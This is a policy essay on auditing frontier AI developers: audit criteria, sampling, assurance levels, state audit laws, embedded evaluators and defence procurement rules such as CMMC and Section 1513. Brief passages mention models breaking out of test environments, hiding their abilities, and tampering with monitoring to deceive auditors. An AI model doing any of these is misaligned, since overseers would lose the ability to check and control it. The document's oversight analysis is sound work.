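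The **criteria** are the statements the auditor judges the company against. They can come from a guide, a law or the company's own policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that nobody has yet written a set for frontier AI that is both widely accepted and detailed enough. The contract should therefore name the document that contains the criteria, and its version. Otherwise the auditor and the client, who is paying for the audit, choose the criteria as they go along.

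Access determines what evidence the auditor can collect. The auditor needs to take the list of accounts directly from the servers, because a spreadsheet from the security team may leave some out. The company may refuse some requests for good reasons, such as privacy law. Brundage and colleagues propose that if the company refuses without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as auditors in other fields do. Without this rule, a company could avoid a bad finding by withholding the evidence for it.

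### Designed, installed and working all year

For each control, the auditor has three things to establish.

- **Is it well designed?** The auditor asks whether the control would meet its objective if it worked perfectly. The 1-megabit limit is slow enough to protect the full file, but not a compressed copy.
- **Does it exist?** The auditor tries to send out a dummy file and finds that the limit is on.
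- **Did it work throughout the period?** The auditor reads 12 months of change records and finds that engineers switched the limit off for nine days in August to move a model to new servers.

The limit worked on 356 of 365 days (97.5%), but on the nine days it was off, a thief could have taken the whole file in 13 minutes. A test on one day in December would not have revealed this gap.

### How many accounts to check

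Suppose the developer also has 2,000 privileged accounts across the company, and its rules require a manager to approve a written reason for each. A script can check that a reason exists, but a person has to judge whether it makes sense. Reading all 2,000 would take too long, so the auditor draws a random sample.

The calculation is the same as for repeated trials of a model. If 5% of the accounts in a large population break the rule:

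- A sample of 25 finds at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%.
- A sample of 59 finds at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%.

An auditor who checks 25 accounts would therefore miss the problem more than one time in four. If only 1% of accounts break the rule, a sample of 59 has about a 45% chance of including one, and the auditor would need to check 299 accounts to raise that chance to 95%.

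These figures assume that the auditor picks the accounts at random from a complete list. If the company picks them, or if its list omits the account that makes the nightly backup, the figures don't hold.

Sampling is also a poor way to find a single weak point. If one account out of 2,000 has a password that 40 engineers can read, a sample of 59 has about a 3% chance of including it, and a thief needs only that account. The auditor should therefore check every account's settings with a script, keep sampling for questions that need human judgement, and hire people to attack the system to find rare exceptions.

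### An opinion or a verdict

Suppose the auditor samples 59 accounts and finds two without a sensible reason, in addition to the nine days in August. The conclusions the auditor can draw depend on the criteria.

If the criterion is "proportionate protections", the auditor has to weigh the faults against everything the developer did well. One auditor could defend the opinion that the protections were proportionate "except for" the gap in August, while another could defend rejecting the whole claim because nine days without a limit was too serious.

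If the criteria require every privileged account to have an approved, specific reason and the limit to apply at all times, the developer fails both. Honest auditors might still disagree about whether a particular reason is specific enough, but they would agree that the nine days violate the second criterion.

If a guide overlooks compressed copies, a developer could still pass every test in it, but an auditor free to give an opinion could point out the gap. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and pass criteria, and to widen the audit's scope when they find something new. They are right that an auditor shouldn't merely confirm results on tests the company picked. But if every auditor uses different criteria, customers can't compare the results, and companies have a reason to look for a lenient auditor. A good audit would report a verdict on each of the guide's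 tests, followed by a signed opinion that addresses what the tests don't cover but can't overturn a failed test.

The company then sees a draft so that it can correct factual errors and, under the proposal, fix problems before the report comes out. This gets faults repaired, but it can also hide how the company behaves when no auditor is present. If managers write the two missing reasons in an afternoon, the accounts comply from then on, but they didn't comply during the year. Nothing the company does in December can change what happened during the nine days in August. The report should therefore keep the original finding and add the date of the repair and the result of a retest.

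### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* bases its proposal on eight principles. Auditors should cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. They should examine the company as a whole, state how confident they are in their conclusions, and have deep but secure access. They should keep their conclusions up to date, be independent and expert, follow a process that others can reproduce, and report clearly. Some contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

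The principle on confidence is the most developed. It leads to four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; limited internal information; written statements from the company | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
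| AAL-2 | Months | Partial access to models' internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use; past incidents; interviews across the company | Problems in systems outside the sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
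| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections; physical tests of hardware; several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An AAL rates how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's security is terrible. RAND's security levels rate the protection, so a careful claim would give both. "SL3, at AAL-1" would mean that an auditor judged the company to meet SL3 after a short review that relied on the company's own statements for much of the evidence.

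In the example, an auditor at AAL-1 would probably have accepted a statement that the limit was on all year. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on direct evidence, so they would be more likely to read the change records. A sample of those records could still miss nine days in August.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits at AAL-1. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4.

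The proposal also lets a conclusion expire when the facts behind it change. If the auditor's conclusion depends on a particular set of network connections, a new connection would suspend it until someone repeats the test. This would suit AI developers, who change their systems constantly, but the industry hasn't agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review. A guide could set that threshold for each control. For the data limit, any new connection to the servers should trigger a review.

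High assurance can't make up for weak criteria. An auditor could spend three years inside a company and still have only a well-informed opinion on whether its protections are "proportionate".

### Certificates that AI companies already hold

AI companies already undergo information-security audits, and OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise the results to business customers. The two best-known kinds of audit produce SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates.

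In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a service provider's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed and in place on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to 12 months. The criteria are general, so the provider describes its own controls and the accountant tests those.

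An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that a company has a system for managing security, in which it assesses its risks, chooses controls and reviews them. The standard's annex lists 93 controls, and a company can leave out any of them if it justifies doing so. A certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly checks.

A Type 2 report covers a period of time, which gives it an advantage over most outside assessments of AI models. Brundage and colleagues describe those assessments as one-off snapshots. An accountant who samples staff departures from every quarter can check whether the company closed former employees' accounts on time in March as well as in December.

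But these audits may leave out the systems that matter most to a frontier developer. The company chooses the scope, and most customers want to know about the service they buy and the data they put into it. Brundage and colleagues warn of a "boundary mismatch", in which a company protects its public product well but leaves its training systems and stored weights more exposed. They note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

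Neither audit requires the company to withstand a particular attacker, so a company can hold both documents without anyone having considered an attack by a foreign intelligence service. The audits also provide little evidence about how models behave, since every login control could work while a model breaks out of its test environment. A customer who receives one of these documents should check whether its stated scope includes the training clusters and the weights.

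### Who pays and who chooses

Under most voluntary commitments, the company chooses and pays the auditor. The National Law Review argues that such an auditor can still do a meaningful review, but that the review's credibility depends on the safeguards for the auditor's independence.

The simplest safeguard is to forbid fees that depend on the result, but this isn't enough because an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Other industries also limit how much an auditor can earn from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. This limit is hard to apply in frontier AI because there are so few companies. If a firm audited only the six signatories of the White House Accord and charged each the same, every client would supply about 17% of its income. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15%, and at least 11 to stay below 10%. Brundage and colleagues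 suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that firms could take on other clients. The second option is better because a firm with plenty of other work can afford to lose a developer's contract.

They also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that lead auditors own no shares in the client, and that people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor. They want an oversight body for the auditors, like the one that supervises American financial auditors. This body could have a second firm repeat an audit, and it could withdraw the accreditation of a firm that did poor work.

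Under the proposal, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for an AAL-3 audit. The proposal also calls for progress on new payment models by the end of 2026. Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. If developers paid into a common fund and an outside body assigned the auditors, a developer could not punish a critical auditor by hiring a different one.

### Too few auditors

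A shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle to auditing than cost. An AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million, which is little compared with the hundreds of millions spent training a model. But an audit team needs to understand AI evaluation, computer security and corporate governance, and many of the experts hold shares in the companies they would audit. Strict independence rules further reduce the number of eligible auditors.

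Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for parts of it. Recent employees of AI companies could do narrow technical tasks without leading the audit. A tiered accreditation programme could train newcomers, including university researchers who want paid work. Auditors may turn down the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits, so the proposal includes legal protection for those who act in good faith and follow established practices.

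A technical guide would also help with the shortage of experts on whether models hide their abilities. If the guide has written tests for ordinary controls, such as sending a dummy file through every connection, a competent network engineer can run them, and the few experts can spend their time on the questions that have no settled test.

### Findings that attackers could read

A developer that publishes an audit finding, such as an open maintenance link, before fixing the problem shows thieves how to get in. But if it never publishes anything about its audits, customers can't distinguish it from a developer that no one has audited.

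Brundage and colleagues propose different versions of the report for different readers. The board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full text. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's signed statement that it is fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes about redactions. Auditors could read the most sensitive material on company premises or on monitored devices, to limit the risk that they leak it.

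The public summary could give the guide and its version, the scope, the assurance level, how many tests the developer failed and how long each repair took. A result such as "Failed two of 40 tests, and passed both on retest after 12 days" would let customers notice if the same developer failed six tests the following year, without revealing where the weak points were.

### Illinois requires an audit

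Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), large developers must hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have no such requirement. Cooley (2026) sees the law as part of a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risks to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended.

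The auditor has to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Such standards govern how an auditor plans the work and gathers evidence, but they don't specify how well a developer must protect its weights.

The audit criteria come from the Act and from the developer. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations and an assessment of the developer's internal controls for compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies those obligations as the Act's requirements for the developer's safety framework. The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).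 If the developer promises in its framework only to "review access regularly", the auditor can check that reviews took place but has little basis for calling them too rare.

A developer could make its audit stricter by adopting a guide with numbered tests in its framework, because the auditor could then check the developer's promises against those tests. A developer that wanted an easy audit would have an incentive to keep its framework vague.

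Outsiders will see only part of the result. The law requires developers to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, a technology reseller. It gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report, according to DLA Piper (2026), though developers must keep that report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards. An official who doubts a redaction may therefore need another legal route to the full text.

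### California registers and designates auditors

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to undergo an audit.

AB 1405 regulates who may carry out AI audits. According to CalMatters' summary of the law, *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Auditors must sign and date a statement that they followed the law's rules, and the public can report misconduct. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking a job with the client for 12 months afterwards, but lawmakers removed this, so an auditor can start job talks with the client within days of signing a favourable report.

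The registry doesn't supply criteria for judging security. The companion law, SB 813, defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An audit against a purely voluntary guide might not count as a covered audit, in which case an unregistered firm could still sell one.

SB 813 creates a higher status, the "independent verification organization", for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The state has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating them. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), applicants submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, so two designated organisations could assess the same developer with different tests. They may accept payment from the developer, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.

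The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis from July, describes an earlier version of the law. Under that version, a state commission would have given auditors common criteria by writing a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for companies that exceed it. The enacted law instead calls for working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. These groups could still recommend a guide with tests, but the law doesn't require them to.

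The courts may give companies some reason to volunteer. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. Under an earlier draft of the bill, courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. Dropping that presumption was sensible while nobody knew how demanding certification would be.

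### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment.

Anthropic had already proposed terms for independent evaluators in June, in a framework for legislation that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. The evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer. It would have access to the developer's most capable models and latest risk report, unredacted, and would get reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review covering how rigorous the report is, whether the redactions are appropriate, and whether the evaluator disagrees with the report's main claims. Apart from protecting confidential information, the developer generally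 couldn't restrict what the evaluator published, including criticism of the developer's conduct during the review.

The right to publish criticism is stronger than anything in the Accord. But under these terms, evaluators judge the developer's account of its risks by their own sense of what is adequate. The result would be an opinion, and evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could apply quite different standards. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that working out exactly which standards AI systems should meet would take years of trial and revision.

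An embedded evaluator can object to problems sooner than an auditor who visits once a year. With access to OpenAI's alerts, an embedded evaluator could have objected on the day in June 2026 when staff let the evaluation continue, while a yearly auditor might have read about it months after the attack on Hugging Face. However, evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may become reluctant to criticise them. Developers could reduce this risk by rotating the evaluators. They could also give evaluators a fixed set of tests to run after every major change, such as trying to reach the internet from inside a rebuilt test environment, and the authority to publish each pass or failure.

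## Procurement: how a contract makes a guide binding

Large customers can do some of what the Illinois audit law does without a new law. A government agency can refuse to buy from any AI developer that doesn't follow a particular technical guide. A developer that signs the contract then has to follow the guide, which stays optional for everyone else. In the United States, a developer that lies about following it may also face a fraud case.

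### From a tender to a fraud case

Suppose an agency wants to use a model from the developer in the earlier example, which limits outbound traffic from its weight servers to 1 megabit a second.

1. The agency cites a guide in its tender. It gives the guide's version, lists the systems that the guide applies to and states what proof it will accept. European agencies could cite ETSI's baseline standard in this way.
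2. The developer supplies the proof, which is either a self-attestation signed by an executive or a certificate from an outside assessor.
3. The contract repeats the developer's statement, requires it to stay true and makes it *material*, which roughly means that it can affect whether the agency pays.
4. If the statement turns out to be false, the agency can demand a repair, withhold payment or end the contract. If the developer knew it was false, the US government can also sue under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim for payment.

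An executive might sign a statement that the limit covers every connection, and an inspector might later find the supplier's unrestricted maintenance link. If the executive knew about the link, the statement was a lie. If nobody had tested the connections, the developer could still be liable, because the act also covers reckless disregard of the truth. A developer that had tested carefully and missed one link would probably have broken the contract without committing fraud. Test records therefore protect an honest developer as well as the buyer.

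These steps work badly if the contract says only that the supplier shall "protect model weights appropriately". A bidder that spends $20 million on security and one that spends $200,000 can both sign, and the one that spends less can offer a lower price. After a theft, the two sides would have to argue about what "appropriately" meant. The government would also struggle to prove fraud, because it has to show that the supplier's statement was false.

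The US Defense Department solves this problem within a single contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, which is part of the department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review* (2026) explains that the clause requires contractors to provide "adequate security", including by implementing the applicable requirements of NIST SP 800-171, Revision 2. "Adequate security" is a principle, but a court can compare a contractor's systems with the specific requirements in the NIST document.

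The department's October 2026 guidance on "unbiased AI" turns two broad principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", into standard contract language, but it doesn't make them fully testable. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, officials can ask suppliers for documents about their models, and a supplier has 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output. Officials can check whether a supplier sent the documents and answered on time. But these terms don't include a test for whether an output is neutral, so the two sides could still argue about that indefinitely.

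### How defence contractors came to need certificates

SP 800-171 contains 110 security requirements, drawn from NIST's larger catalogue, SP 800-53. They apply to outside organisations that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as technical drawings of military equipment. Defence contractors had until the end of 2017 to implement them, and the US Department of Defense mostly relied on contractors' own statements that they had done so. In 2019, the department's inspector general found that contractors were not applying the requirements consistently.

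Congress responded with a provision in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020. The department then created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it later simplified to three levels. *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026) describes Level 1 as covering ordinary contract information that isn't public.

| Level | What the contractor must do | Assessor under the original plan | Assessor since July 2026 |
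|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apply basic safeguards, such as limiting access to authorised users | The contractor | The contractor |
| 2 | Apply all 110 requirements of SP 800-171 to protect CUI | The contractor or an accredited outside organisation, depending on the contract | The contractor |
| 3 | Add protections from SP 800-172 against advanced attackers | The department's own assessment centre | Officials may not require a Level 3 assessment |

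The department planned to phase in the assessments. Self-assessments began on 10 November 2025, and widespread outside certification was to follow a year later. A contractor that assesses itself reports its result in a government database and, as McDermott notes, has to affirm that it continues to comply. A contractor that switches off a control after passing can't truthfully sign that affirmation.

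The original plan is a sensible model for AI because it has two features that most voluntary AI commitments lack. It requires expensive outside assessment only for suppliers that hold sensitive material, and it applies the same written requirements to every contractor at a given level.

### Why the department suspended outside certification

On 13 July 2026, the department suspended outside certification, four months before it was due to expand. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* (2026) explains that officials may now require only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, and must remove demands for outside certification from current tenders. Contractors must still meet SP 800-171, and the department still inspects some of them itself.

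The official reason was cost. According to Byte Back (2026), the department cited Small Business Administration data to claim that CMMC had driven small and non-traditional companies out of defence work. At a congressional hearing in November, Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, said he had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and make any repairs. That is nearly $40,000 per person. But Derek Kernus, whose firm sells compliance services starting at $22,500, calls such figures a misconception in ExecutiveBiz's *Aethon Security CEO on Why Contractors Can't Pause CMMC*. Both men have a commercial interest in the question, and the starting price may leave out repairs that Lattie's quote included.

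There were also too few assessors. Smith reports that about 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification, but only 92 organisations were authorised to assess them in December 2025. To assess them all in three years, each organisation would have to complete about 290 assessments a year, or more than one every working day. Frontier AI also has too few auditors, although far fewer companies need one.

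The department asked contractors for their views and received more than 1,100 responses. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that over half supported the suspension. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said CMMC should be more dynamic and rely less on assessments at a single point in time. She is right that such an assessment can miss a control that someone switches off later. But replacing the outside assessor with the contractor's own staff doesn't fix this, and it removes an independent check.

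Several groups want to fix the programme without weakening it. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in their work continuing, supports cutting duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations. EDUCAUSE, the universities' technology association, wants more flexible requirements and better access to the department's experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

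The most promising proposal is to reduce how much information needs protection. Witnesses at the November hearing said officials mark information inconsistently, so companies secure entire packages of data when only a small part is sensitive (MeriTalk, *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*). Lattie said the department's own task force had concluded that clearer marking had the greatest potential to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. A contract for AI could avoid this problem by naming the assets it covers, such as model weights and training checkpoints, instead of using a broad phrase like "all sensitive AI data".

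The task force has outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the suspension was still in force as of the November hearing. Many contractors have continued with certification anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by the assessment firm Redspin already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it. Contractors that answer an assessor's survey may be keener on certification than those that don't. Still, large contractors have their own reasons to prefer certified subcontractors, so some demand for certification can outlast the government's rule.

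### What happens to a contractor that signs falsely

Without outside certification, the department relies more heavily on the False Claims Act to deter false self-assessments. On 3 November 2026, the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, two related companies that had worked on contracts for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA.

Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes allegations that the companies failed to implement required controls, went long periods without a written security plan, and submitted inaccurate assessments. They also allegedly stored defence information with a cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the security level in their contracts. Because the companies settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

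The government did not allege a specific cyberattack or data breach. It could bring the case because the contracts named documents and controls that investigators could show were missing. If the contracts had required only "proportionate" security, the government would probably have had to wait for a breach and then argue that better protection was reasonable.

But the act is slow. The alleged false claims began in January 2018, nearly nine years before the settlement. A thief who copied a developer's weights during that time would still have them after the developer paid. The threat of a lawsuit gives executives a reason to check before signing, but a buyer that needs the weights kept secret should also send someone to test the servers.

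Vague claims about AI can create liability too. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) warns suppliers against overstating a model's accuracy in a bid or implying that it has been validated in conditions where it hasn't. A developer might call its test environments "fully isolated" on its website without much legal risk, but if it makes that claim in a government bid, it should be able to show who has tried to break the isolation.

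The White House Accord doesn't create this kind of liability, because a signatory isn't asking the government for money when it promises internal controls. An agency could change that by citing the companies' minimum internal standards, due by 31 January 2027, in its next contract. This would work only if the agency could read the standards and they were specific enough that a company could fail to meet them.

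### One assessment for many buyers

If ten agencies each sent their own auditors to the same developer, they would disrupt its work repeatedly and occupy scarce experts with nearly identical audits. The ten audits would cost at least $10 million in total, based on the $1 million per audit that Brundage and colleagues suggest for their second assurance level.

FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, avoids much of this duplication. A cloud provider has its service assessed against one of several baselines drawn from SP 800-53, and other agencies can then reuse the results. Each agency still decides whether the service is safe enough for its own purpose, but it doesn't have to repeat the testing. Other contracts can also refer to the baselines, as in the ILC case, where the cloud provider had to match FedRAMP's "Moderate" baseline.

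Reuse also spreads mistakes. If the assessor misses a maintenance link, all ten agencies rely on the same wrong result. An agency with a more demanding use should therefore read the assessment's scope and pay for any extra tests it needs, such as an attempt to steal a dummy weight file. This would still cost much less than a full second audit.

The Defense Department hasn't decided how to reuse approvals for commercial AI on classified networks. In October 2026 it ordered a study of whether a reciprocal or common authorisation would be feasible there, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

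### Section 1513: a security framework for military AI

CMMC protects the government's information on a contractor's computers. A commercial model's weights generally belong to the developer and contain no government drawings, so CMMC probably doesn't cover them. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, is meant to extend protection to the AI itself.

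The law covers any AI or machine-learning system that the Defense Department acquires and the components used to develop and deploy it. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), explicitly includes model weights, source code, training data, details of the methods and algorithms, and the software used to evaluate whether the system is trustworthy. It applies to anyone who develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under an agreement with the department.

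The Secretary of Defense must develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for this technology. It must cover insider threats, staff training, supply chains, tampering, theft and accidental exposure, continuous monitoring, and incident reporting. Protection should be proportional to the risk that theft of the system or tampering with it would pose to national security or foreign policy. The framework must prioritize the most capable systems. Its strictest tier should offer protection similar to that of "national security systems", the legal category that includes computers used for intelligence work and weapons.

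Section 1513 therefore sets out general principles and requires the department to turn them into more specific requirements. Its terms "proportional" and "similar" are as open to interpretation as the wording of the British code. The department must, as far as feasible, build on NIST's SP 800 series and extend existing schemes such as CMMC, so it could reuse their numbered controls and assessment procedures. It could also borrow from RAND's 262 controls for SL3 or the draft SL5 standard, though the law mentions neither.

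#### From framework to contract

The department must then amend DFARS, or take "other similar action", to make contractors follow the framework. The requirements have to fit each contractor's task as closely as practicable. A company that only hosts a finished model, for example, shouldn't have to meet rules written for a training cluster.

The law also requires the department to weigh the costs of the security requirements, including slower AI development, against their benefits. As far as feasible, the department should compare competing requirements openly. For example, it could compare a strict limit on outbound data, which would burden researchers every day, with a requirement that two people approve each access to the weights. If the approval rule blocked most of the same thefts with less delay, it would be the better choice for many contracts.

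The result of this comparison depends heavily on who makes it. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) contrast the law with a January 2026 strategy memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth containing the line "speed wins". They expect that Congress will have to press the department to take the security risks seriously. A department in a hurry could satisfy the duty to weigh costs by estimating that delay has a high cost and theft a low probability. If it published its estimates, outsiders could at least challenge them.

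#### What the department has delivered

Section 1513 gives no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. Its only fixed date was 16 June 2026, when the department had to update congressional committees on its progress. By early December, there was no public report that the department had delivered the update or completed the framework. The department may have sent the update privately, since the law doesn't require publication.

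The rules could take years even if work is under way. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* notes that changes to purchasing regulations can take two to four years or longer. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) cites CMMC as a warning. Its first contract requirements came almost six years after the 2020 act, and the same pace would put AI security rules in contracts in late 2031.

The department has worked faster on another AI requirement. The White House budget office issued its memo on unbiased AI a week before section 1513 became law, and the department had contract templates ready in about ten months. Templates for requesting documents are much easier to write than a security framework with tests, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it suggests that priorities explain some of the framework's delay.

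The suspension of CMMC adds another difficulty. In January 2026, Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) predicted that the department would keep CMMC and extend it to AI. The department says it intends to reform CMMC rather than abolish it, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). But an AI framework built on CMMC as it now operates would rely mostly on developers' self-assessments, which makes it a poor choice for protecting model weights that foreign intelligence services want to steal.

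Congress has asked for other security documents that could fill part of the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists section 1512, on a security policy for the department's own AI systems, and section 6601, which directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by states. The agency knows more about state attackers than almost anyone, so its guidance could supply useful controls for the strictest contracts.

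### How much pressure a buyer can apply

The Defense Department may not be able to dictate security to frontier developers, even though it is a huge customer. In 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four of them, and training a single frontier model can cost that much. If a security requirement delayed a developer's next model by several months, the developer might reasonably prefer to lose the contract.

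A buyer has more power over any one supplier than over all of them together. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. It left out Anthropic, with which it was in dispute over limits on the military use of Claude. The department could do without one developer because others were available. But if it required protection against state attackers and none of the eight could provide that, it would have to waive the requirement or go without advanced AI.

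Going without would be difficult under current policy. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, requires the department to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. It also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, as Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026) describes. The government was willing to drop Anthropic in the dispute over how the department could use its model, but that doesn't show that it would drop a supplier for protecting model weights poorly.

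Buyers can gain leverage by requiring the same guide. If the department, civilian agencies and large banks all did this, a developer that refused to comply would lose much more than $200 million. A requirement that takes effect in stages would also be harder to refuse. For example, a contract could require RAND's SL3 within a year, which RAND's researchers consider feasible, and tie later payments to progress beyond it.

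### The product and the laboratory

A contract, like the security certificates AI companies already hold, may cover only the product the agency buys. It should also cover everywhere else the developer keeps that model's weights, including research clusters.

Section 1513 appears to reach that far, because it covers the components of an acquired system throughout its development. But it doesn't cover a model that the department hasn't acquired. A developer's newest and most capable model, still in training, could fall outside the rules when it's most valuable to steal. It would gain indirect protection if the developer kept it on the same protected servers as an older, acquired model, but the developer could keep it elsewhere.

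Another gap arises when the department buys a model through a reseller. The law applies to companies that have an agreement with the department, so the developer may not be covered. The reseller may also know little about the developer's security. In its unbiased-AI guidance, the department concedes that the information available will vary with a contractor's role and its relationship with the developer, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). The usual remedy is a flow-down clause, which requires a contractor to include the same terms in its own contracts with suppliers. DFARS 252.204-7012 already has one for certain subcontractors.

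Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed a more direct route in their bill, S. 5601. It would apply to companies that have or seek at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that these companies would have to describe how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of model weights, and recertify this information every 90 days. They would also have to report acute national security risks within 72 hours.

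The bill seems to cover all of a company's models, not just those it sells to the department, which would help with unreleased models. But it mainly requires reporting, so a developer could comply by truthfully describing weak security every 90 days. The bill would be stronger if each report had to list the numbered controls the developer had failed. The senators introduced it in September 2026, and it will expire if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

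### Small suppliers

Certification costs favour large companies. Writing a security plan takes about as much effort for a firm of five people as for one of 50, and a large supplier can spread the cost over many contracts. Frontier developers can afford an assessment, but many of the companies they work with are small, including those that test models and label training data.

Exempting small suppliers would be risky. An attacker who can't get into a developer's own network may try a contractor's, and the open internet connection behind Anthropic's 2026 incidents was in test environments run by a partner. Witnesses at the November hearing proposed a better solution, secure online environments where small companies could work with sensitive material without building their own systems. A frontier developer could offer its partners the same thing. A five-person testing firm would log in to the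 developer's assessed environment and never hold a copy of the weights, so its contract would need only a short list of controls on its staff and their laptops.

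## Spreading one guide across the sector and keeping it current

A purchase contract binds only the companies that choose to sell to the buyer. A guide will cover the whole sector only if most frontier developers adopt the same one, either because it benefits them or because they are required to. The guide's owner then has to update it as models and attackers change.

### Why a developer might join

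The most direct benefit of a shared guide is that one audit can serve many customers. A developer that would otherwise pay for ten audits at $1 million each saves $9 million.

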